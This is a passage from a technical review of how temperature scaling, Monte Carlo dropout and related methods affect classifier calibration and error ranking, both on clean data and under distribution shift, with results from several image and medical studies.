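The entropy score could therefore explain some or all of dropout's poor result on ImageNet, but entropy did almost no harm on the other clean datasets that Jaeger and colleagues used. On wildlife photographs, for example, the plain network scored 62.3 with confidence and 62.7 with entropy. AURC also rewards accuracy, and dropout made the CIFAR-100 network more accurate as well. Settling the question would require ranking the 11 ImageNet networks' dropout predictions by average confidence.

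### Why other studies found no benefit from temperature scaling

Zhu and colleagues tested temperature scaling on several networks and datasets. A temperature fitted on validation images made error detection slightly worse. One fitted on the test images themselves hardly improved it, which rules out a poorly fitted temperature as the main problem.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* also reports little change in ranking from temperature scaling. It measures the gap between a model's accuracy at each coverage and the accuracy a perfect ranking would give. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of three image networks on CIFAR-100 but left this gap almost the same. The result was similar for Gemma 3 4B, a language model, on multiple-choice questions. Averaging five separately trained or fine-tuned models narrowed the gap in both cases.

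The number of classes may account for part of the disagreement with Galil and colleagues. They used images from 1,000 classes, while the other two papers mostly used image datasets with 10 to 196 classes. More classes leave more room for the order to change. But all 523 ImageNet classifiers had the same 1,000 classes, and some still got worse, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

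Differences between the networks are a more likely reason for the disagreement than the choice of score, since all three studies ranked predictions by softmax confidence after scaling. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary training on a kind of network that is usually overconfident, so their fitted temperatures were probably above 1. Galil and colleagues also found that temperatures above 1 tended to hurt the ranking. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

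Rounding can also make temperature scaling look better than it is. With standard 32-bit numbers, a two-class confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, so all predictions above that margin are tied. Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding lowered the failure AUROC of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 0.949 to 0.859. Switching to 64-bit numbers reduces these ties. Applying a temperature above 1 before the softmax also reduces them, so a study that uses 32-bit numbers could report a better ranking after temperature scaling even with two classes. Rounding is unlikely to explain the improvements on ImageNet, because they mostly came with temperatures below 1, which cause more confidences to round to 1.

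Temperature scaling also can't use information that is missing from the logits. In another test on CIFAR-100, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* trained a small extra network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. This network did much better than the classifier's own confidence, with or without temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10 it did barely better, which suggests that the classifier's confidence already contained most of the available information about errors.

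### Better calibration with a worse ranking

Some methods that improve calibration during training damage the ranking much more than temperature scaling does. Zhu and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 in several ways:

| Training | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 |
| Mixup | 0.869 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 |

Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, cut the ECE from 4.14% to 1.60% and left the ranking almost unchanged. Mixup cut the ECE to 2.97% but made the ranking clearly worse. Label smoothing worsened the ranking most because it lowered the confidence of correct predictions, so their confidence scores overlapped more with those of incorrect predictions.

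This matters under distribution shift because label smoothing was part of the training combination that Roschewitz and colleagues found best calibrated on new data sources before any correction. A hospital that wants accurate probabilities might choose that combination, but ordinary training might work better if the goal is to refer likely errors to a specialist. However, the CIFAR-10 results come from clean images, and on CIFAR-100 label smoothing lowered the same network's failure AUROC by only 0.02.

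### Ranking under distribution shift

Jaeger and colleagues compared many confidence scores on clean data and under several kinds of shift. They included plain softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout but not temperature scaling. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, with dropout predictions ranked by average confidence. The vision transformer was pretrained on ImageNet.

| Test data | Convolutional, plain | Convolutional, dropout | Transformer, plain | Transformer, dropout |
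|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 5.62 | 5.23 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 9.77 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 70.2 | 67.0 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, new varieties of known classes | 230 | 217 | 70.0 | 76.3 |
| Wildlife cameras, shifted | 69.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 145 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 62.5 | 304 |

Dropout improved the convolutional network's results in every row of the table except the new hospital. It also improved the transformer's results on both clean CIFAR datasets, but made them worse on all four shifts. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout nearly doubled the transformer's AURC. Someone who tested the transformer only on clean CIFAR images would have chosen dropout and got worse results on shifted images.

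The tissue slides allow an indirect comparison with temperature scaling because they have only two classes. Scaling would change neither the predictions nor their ranking by confidence, so its AURC would equal the plain network's. Dropout therefore ranked errors worse than temperature scaling would have on the new hospital's slides. The gap was wide with the transformer, but with the convolutional network the difference between 143 and 151 may not mean much, because results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs.

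AURC doesn't show whether dropout ranked the transformer's errors worse or simply caused more of them. A plain network with an AURC of 0.0625 could be wrong on 6% of the slides and rank them at random, or wrong on 33% and rank them perfectly. Jaeger and colleagues report that on clean CIFAR images, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict errors, had a higher failure AUROC than dropout, but dropout had the better AURC because its network made fewer errors.

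*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that the gap to a perfect ranking grew as corruption of CIFAR-10 images became more severe. This finding is also hard to interpret, because the gap can grow under shift just because accuracy falls, even if confidence separates right from wrong predictions as well as before. Galil and colleagues calculated the area of the gap for two models that rank predictions at random, and it was 0.18 for the model with 80% accuracy and 0.32 for the one with 20%.

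The more elaborate dropout scores brought no general advantage. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, mutual information ranked the convolutional network's errors worse than average confidence did, with an AURC of 88.2 compared with 81.4 (lower is better). Mutual information should have been most useful on shifted data if it measured epistemic uncertainty well. Overall, Jaeger and colleagues found that no published alternative beat softmax confidence, from either a plain or a dropout network, across a realistic range of shifts.

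### Choosing which pixels to check

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* tests whether uncertainty can help people check maps of blood vessels in retinal photographs. A network labels each pixel as vessel or background, and a rule then decides which pixels to pass to a human reviewer. The dropout version ranks pixels by mutual information over 30 passes. The alternative runs the network on six flipped or rotated copies of each photograph and ranks pixels by how much the results vary.

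| | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Failure AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.722 |
| Flips and rotations | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.881 |

Temperature scaling left the ranking unchanged, as it always does with two classes. It also did not improve deferral, and it made calibration slightly worse on the 20 test photographs.

Changing the deferral rule made a much larger difference. With one fixed threshold on the dropout uncertainty, reviewers would check 33.4% of the pixels, and the error rate on the rest would fall from 6.6% to 4.8%. A second rule multiplied the uncertainty by a number that is 1 when the predicted probability is 0.5 and 0 when it is 0 or 1. Reviewers would then check only 10.9% of the pixels, and the error rate on the rest would fall to 3.4%. Mutual information evidently left out something useful in the average probability, which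 agrees with its weak results in the image classification study.

The study doesn't show whether dropout ranked errors better than the plain network's own confidence would have. Its results table gives the plain network a failure AUROC of 0.5, which is what a network with no uncertainty score would get.

Two further experiments measured ranking under shift, apparently with dropout.

| Test photographs | Dice score (overlap with true vessels) | Failure AUROC |
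|---|---|---|
| First experiment: original dataset | 0.791 | 0.850 |
| Adult patients, another dataset | 0.727 | 0.846 |
| Children, another dataset | 0.726 | 0.835 |
| Second experiment: no added damage | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Mild noise and blur | 0.517 | 0.648 |
| Strong noise and blur, lower resolution | 0.186 | 0.655 |

On new patients and cameras, the network drew the vessels less accurately, but its uncertainty estimates ranked errors almost as well as before. Mild noise and blur worsened this ranking much more. Stronger noise and blur made the vessel maps far less accurate but did not worsen the ranking further. The drop in accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of how much the ranking worsened.

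The failure AUROC on the original dataset differs between these experiments and the deferral test, so values are comparable only within the same experiment. The small drops on the new datasets could be due to chance, because the failure AUROC varied between 0.71 and 0.83 when the researcher repeated training on different subsets of the photographs.

### Detecting unknown classes is a different task

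A score that is good at detecting inputs from unknown classes can be bad at detecting ordinary errors. Jaeger and colleagues compared softmax confidence with the largest raw logit on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. The raw logit was better at separating correctly classified familiar images from another dataset's unknown classes, with an AURC of 270 against 321 for softmax confidence. It was worse at detecting the network's errors on familiar images, with an AURC of 87.6 against 70.2.

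Whether dropout helped also depended on the task. On the shifted wildlife photographs, it worsened the transformer's AURC from 70.6 to 145. In a separate test with animal classes left out of training, it improved the AURC from 267 to 163. Galil and colleagues likewise report that dropout did well on unknown classes in a companion study, although it had lowered the failure AUROC on known ones.

Dropout doesn't reliably help with unknown classes either. It raised the CIFAR-100 transformer's AURC from 456 to 490 when the model was given photographs of house numbers.

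A network can also be right about an unfamiliar input. For example, it may correctly label a kind of bear it has never seen. A good error detector should accept that answer, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs might reject it. A high score for detecting unknown classes is therefore no evidence that a method will find the errors a hospital or a wildlife survey most often faces.

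## Experiments that combine the methods or refit the temperature

Temperature scaling and Monte Carlo dropout correct confidence in different ways, so engineers can use both on the same network. The temperature sets the overall level of confidence, and dropout lowers it on inputs where predictions vary across dropout masks. Together they calibrate better than either alone on some familiar image sets, but there is little evidence on how well the combination works under shift. Other researchers keep temperature scaling and try to adjust the temperature to the data.

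### Scaling before or after averaging

Dropout gives each input S sets of logits, one per pass. One way to combine the methods is to divide the logits of every pass by T and then average the probabilities:

$$\bar p=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z^{(s)}}{T}\right)$$

Another option is to average the probabilities first, take their logarithms, divide those by T and apply the softmax. *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps* (Qian, Liang and Adams, 2025) adds a third option, which divides only the average logits by T and leaves each pass's distance from that average unchanged.

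The table compares the confidence under each option at a temperature of 2, using the two inputs from the earlier dropout example. The four masks disagree on one input and agree on the other.

| | Masks disagree | Masks agree |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Scale every pass, then average | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Average, then scale | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Scale only the average logits | 0.60 | 0.61 |

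Scaling every pass brings the masks' predictions closer together, which reverses part of the drop in confidence caused by their disagreement. The input on which the masks disagree therefore ends up with the higher confidence. In practice, each option would get its own fitted temperature, which would remove most of the difference in overall confidence but not the difference in how the options treat disagreement.

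Scaling every pass can also change the predicted class, unlike the usual temperature scaling or scaling after averaging. Suppose that, with two classes, the first class's logit minus the second's is 1 under three dropout masks and −5 under a fourth. The average probability of the first class is 0.55 at T = 1 but 0.49 at T = 2. A higher temperature in every pass also doesn't always increase the entropy of the average. Qian and colleagues give a three-class example in which doubling the temperature in every pass makes an almost uniform average very slightly less uniform.

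Qian and colleagues compared the three options on five networks trained on CIFAR-100, with 200 passes per image. Scaling only the average logits always gave a lower ECE than scaling every pass. Averaging first was best at distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from images of house numbers and classrooms. Scaling every pass did worst overall, but the differences were small.

Averaging the passes first also makes the temperature easiest to fit. With 8,000 calibration images and 100 classes, the fit requires storing 800,000 numbers, whereas keeping the logits from all 200 passes requires storing 160 million.

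### Combined results on clean images

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2019), in *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference*, applied temperature scaling to each pass before averaging. They used dropout only before the last layer, at a rate of 0.5, and averaged 25 passes. They fitted the temperature T on 5,000 validation images with dropout switched on.

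| ECE on clean test images | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-169, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 8.95% | 29.63% | 30.62% |
| Dropout | 8.41% | 24.62% | 23.98% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.40% | 3.50% | 6.10% |
| Both | 0.47% | 1.92% | 2.89% |

Most of the reduction in error came from temperature scaling, which alone removed between 7.6 and 26.1 percentage points, while dropout alone removed at most 6.6. But adding dropout to the scaled network cut the remaining error by about half or more.

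Laves and colleagues also introduced the uncertainty calibration error (UCE), which uses the entropy of the averaged probabilities instead of confidence. It divides the entropy by its maximum, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and compares the result with the error rate in each bin. With dropout, scaling lowered the UCE from 7.60% to 5.27% on CIFAR-10 and from about 30% to below 3% for both CIFAR-100 networks.

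The UCE is hard to interpret because entropy need not equal the error rate even when the probabilities are right. For example, a two-class model that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero. Its normalised entropy is 0.47 and its error rate is 0.10, so its UCE is 0.37. A fall in UCE is therefore weaker evidence of better calibration than a fall in ECE.

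The two measures did diverge in a follow-up by Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020). They placed Gaussian dropout, which adds normally distributed noise instead of switching units off, between all the weight layers and again used 25 passes. They averaged the ECE and UCE over the classes. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE for all six combinations of network and dataset, for example from 32.4% to 12.9% for DenseNet-169 on CIFAR-100. But on photographs of house numbers, it raised the UCE of both networks, from 2.07% to 3.47% and from 2.47% to 5.08%.

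### Mixing in unfamiliar images

The 2020 follow-up also tested the combination on images from unknown classes. Laves and colleagues started with 100 familiar test images and replaced them step by step with images from another dataset, measuring the batch's average entropy after each step. Without scaling, the average hardly rose in some cases once more than half the images were unfamiliar. With scaling, it kept rising, and they conclude that calibrated dropout can detect unfamiliar data robustly.

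This conclusion goes further than the experiment. If the network treats each image separately, the expected average entropy is a straight line in the unfamiliar share f:

$$(1-f)\,\bar H_{\text{familiar}}+f\,\bar H_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

The levelling off past 50% may therefore reflect which 100 images were in the batch. Scaling can make the line steeper, which would help someone watching for a change in a stream of images. But a steeper line doesn't show that entropy is any better at separating individual familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

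Qian and colleagues measured that separation directly with an AUROC, and temperature scaling improved the AUROC for all five dropout networks. Neither team tested the combination on corrupted images or on known classes from a new source, so these experiments don't show whether the combination keeps confidence in line with accuracy as familiar objects become harder to recognise.

### When averaging lowers confidence that is already too low

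Dropout averaging usually acts like a temperature of at least 1, so it should make an underconfident network even less confident. For example, two networks in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, a July 2026 study of brain scans, sorted MRI images into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". They were right on about 96% of the test images, but their confidence was lower than that. The paper attributes this underconfidence to label smoothing in training.

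| ECE | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, dropout off | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Average of 20 dropout passes | 0.070 | 0.074 |
| Single pass, temperature near 0.62 | 0.020 | 0.016 |

The paper states that either averaging or a single temperature restores calibration, but its figures support this only for the temperature. The small increases in ECE after averaging could be due to chance, since the transformer's ECE varied from 0.064 to 0.081 between training runs, but averaging clearly did not correct the underconfidence.

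A temperature below 1 might have corrected the averaged probabilities as well, but the study fitted a temperature only to the single-pass probabilities. It also had no images from another hospital, where a shift that made the networks overconfident could reverse the result.

### A calibration order that one temperature reversed

Temperature scaling can change which of two uncertainty methods looks better calibrated. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo dropout with variational training, which learns a mean and a variance for every weight. Both methods averaged 64 passes. In one task, the model made yes-or-no judgments about photographs. The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling, and the share of questions the model could answer with an error rate of at most 1%.

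| Model and method | ECE before | ECE after | Coverage at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3 base, plain | 0.059 | 0.011 | 11.6% |
| BEiT-3 base, dropout | 0.016 | 0.011 | 16.0% |
| BEiT-3 base, variational | 0.031 | 0.009 | 23.4% |
| BEiT-3 large, plain | 0.041 | 0.012 | 41.1% |
| BEiT-3 large, dropout | 0.017 | 0.009 | 44.7% |
| BEiT-3 large, variational | 0.029 | 0.006 | 49.2% |

Dropout had lower ECE than variational training before scaling but higher ECE afterwards. The differences after scaling are only 0.002 and 0.003, so the new order is less certain than the loss of dropout's advantage. Coverage did not change, as expected with two classes.

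The two corrections can complement each other. After temperature scaling, the plain models' ECE was almost as low as with dropout, using one sixty-fourth as many passes. But dropout let the models answer about four percentage points more of the questions at the same error rate. The extra passes would therefore add little here for someone who needs only calibrated probabilities on familiar data, but more for someone who wants the model to decline uncertain questions.

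Wieczorek and colleagues used vector scaling, which can reorder predictions, on a second task where the models chose among 3,129 possible answers. The changes in coverage were small. For example, the large dropout model's coverage at 1% error rose from 34.5% to 36.1%. Both scaling experiments used familiar data.

### Fitting on perturbed data

The remaining methods try to make the temperature follow a shift without labelled examples from the shifted data.

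In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) perturb the calibration examples before fitting the post-hoc calibrator. The labels stay valid because a slightly damaged picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the method needs no new data. They report substantially better calibration under shift across a wide range of networks and tasks.

In the earlier blur example, fitting the two-class network's temperature on equal numbers of clean and blurred images gives 2.87 instead of 2.

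| | Accuracy | Confidence, T fitted on clean images | Confidence, T fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Blurred images | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The gap on blurred images shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12, but the network is now underconfident by 0.08 on clean ones. A single temperature can only be a compromise between the conditions in the calibration set. How well it works depends on how much damage the engineers add and how closely that damage resembles the real shift. With the unrelated textures that Roschewitz and colleagues used, engineers don't have to guess the form of the shift.

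### Fitting across several domains

If a hospital network already has labelled images from several sites, engineers could pool them and fit one temperature, which would again be a compromise. They could instead use the differences between sites to learn when confidence should be lower.

In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fit a temperature for each source of data, then train a linear model to predict the temperature from the network's internal features. This gives each new image its own temperature without needing a label. On three benchmark datasets, the method calibrated better than existing methods on both familiar and new sources.

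In the blur example, the separate temperatures would be 2 for clean images and 6.8 for blurred ones. If the internal features reveal the blur, both groups can get the right confidence. The method needs labelled data from several sources that differ in ways resembling the next shift. A site with a new kind of scanner could produce images whose features fall outside the range the linear model learned from.

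### A temperature that depends on the input

Other methods use the ordinary calibration set to learn how to predict a temperature for each input from the input itself or its logits. They need no data from other sources, but they need enough calibration examples to fit more parameters. Qian and colleagues note that the extra flexibility can improve calibration substantially, but more complex methods have not consistently outperformed temperature scaling.

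Under shift there is a further difficulty. A flexible correction learns from familiar inputs only, and nothing in the fit controls what it does to unfamiliar ones. Qian and colleagues tested this with a curve that compresses large logits more than small ones. At a logit of z, its slope is

$$\frac1T\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{a(z-b)}}$$

where a sets how quickly the slope falls and b sets where. Ordinary temperature scaling has the constant slope 1/T.

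In one version, Qian and colleagues fitted T by ordinary temperature scaling and kept it fixed while fitting a and b. The curve could then never separate two logits more than temperature scaling does. This version had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on clean CIFAR-100 images for all five networks, and it detected house numbers and classrooms about as well.

A version that fitted all three parameters together was worse at detecting unfamiliar images, although its ECE on clean images was similar. For one network, it made the predictions more certain on 60% of the house numbers, none of which belonged to a known class.

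### Using the inner layers

*Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling* (Khalifa, Mozer and colleagues, 2022) uses the inner layers of the network instead. It attaches a small linear classifier to each of several layers and trains these classifiers on the original training data. It then multiplies each layer's logits by that layer's own weight, adds them up and applies the softmax. The method uses the calibration set only to fit these weights, at most 20 in the paper's experiments, so it needs no more held-out data than temperature scaling.

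Confidence then depends on whether the layers agree. Suppose the last layer has a weight of 0.4 and an earlier one has 0.3. If their margins for the same class are 4 and 2, the combined margin is 2.2 and the confidence is 0.90. If blur lowers the earlier layer's margin to −1, the combined margin is 1.3 and the confidence falls to 0.79, although the last layer's logits haven't changed.

On clean ImageNet images, the method had an ECE of 0.023, compared with 0.060 for temperature scaling. It also did better on average on corrupted images, especially severely corrupted ones. The evidence is weaker for CIFAR-100, where one statistical test found a clear improvement in ECE and another did not (p = 0.148).

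Khalifa and colleagues also combined their method with Monte Carlo dropout. At a dropout rate of 0.2, adding their method lowered the dropout network's ECE from 0.019 to 0.0045 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.035 to 0.016 on CIFAR-100, but the NLL on CIFAR-100 rose slightly, from 0.709 to 0.716. They don't report results on corrupted images for this combination.

The method requires access to the inner layers, so it can't correct a model that returns only its final probabilities. Its weights also stay fixed after the fit. If a shift causes the same errors in all the layers, their predictions will still match and confidence will stay high.

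### Averaging over altered copies of the input

Small changes to an image can also reveal a network's uncertainty if they alter its answer. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner, in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration* (2023), run each image through the network once unchanged and four times with random flips, small rotations and slight changes in zoom, shape and brightness. They average the five sets of logits and divide the average by a temperature fitted in the usual way on unaltered images. This takes five times the computation of a plain prediction but requires no extra data or dropout.

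One study tested nine networks on CIFAR images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Averaging over copies lowered the ECE of temperature scaling for every kind of corruption on CIFAR-100, but calibration still got worse as the corruption became stronger.

One test of natural shift used skin images. The networks learned to tell melanoma from harmless moles on images from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland, and then classified images from New York and Sydney. The copies improved the Brier score and NLL at both new sites. The table shows the results for a ResNet-34 that classified only the New York images on which its confidence was above a threshold.

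| Threshold | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Scaling with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 72.6% right on 760 images | 75.2% right on 540 | 78.7% right on 540 |
| 0.95 | 74.3% right on 666 images | 83.8% right on 130 | 85.7% right on 119 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the copies raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points without sending any more images to a specialist. But the network remained overconfident. Only 85.7% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.95 were right. The accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because calling every New York image a harmless mole would have been right 74% of the time.

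With the copies, average accuracy on the original skin images rose from 85.1% to 86.9%, but the ECE also rose, from 2.7% to 3.3%. The rise in ECE may be chance, since the ECE varied by about a percentage point between networks. It may also have occurred because Hekler and colleagues fitted the temperature to single images and then applied it to averages, which usually have less extreme logits.

The method averages logits instead of probabilities, so the altered copies reduce confidence only when they shrink the average margin. They can also fail to reveal a shift that leaves the network equally wrong on every copy.
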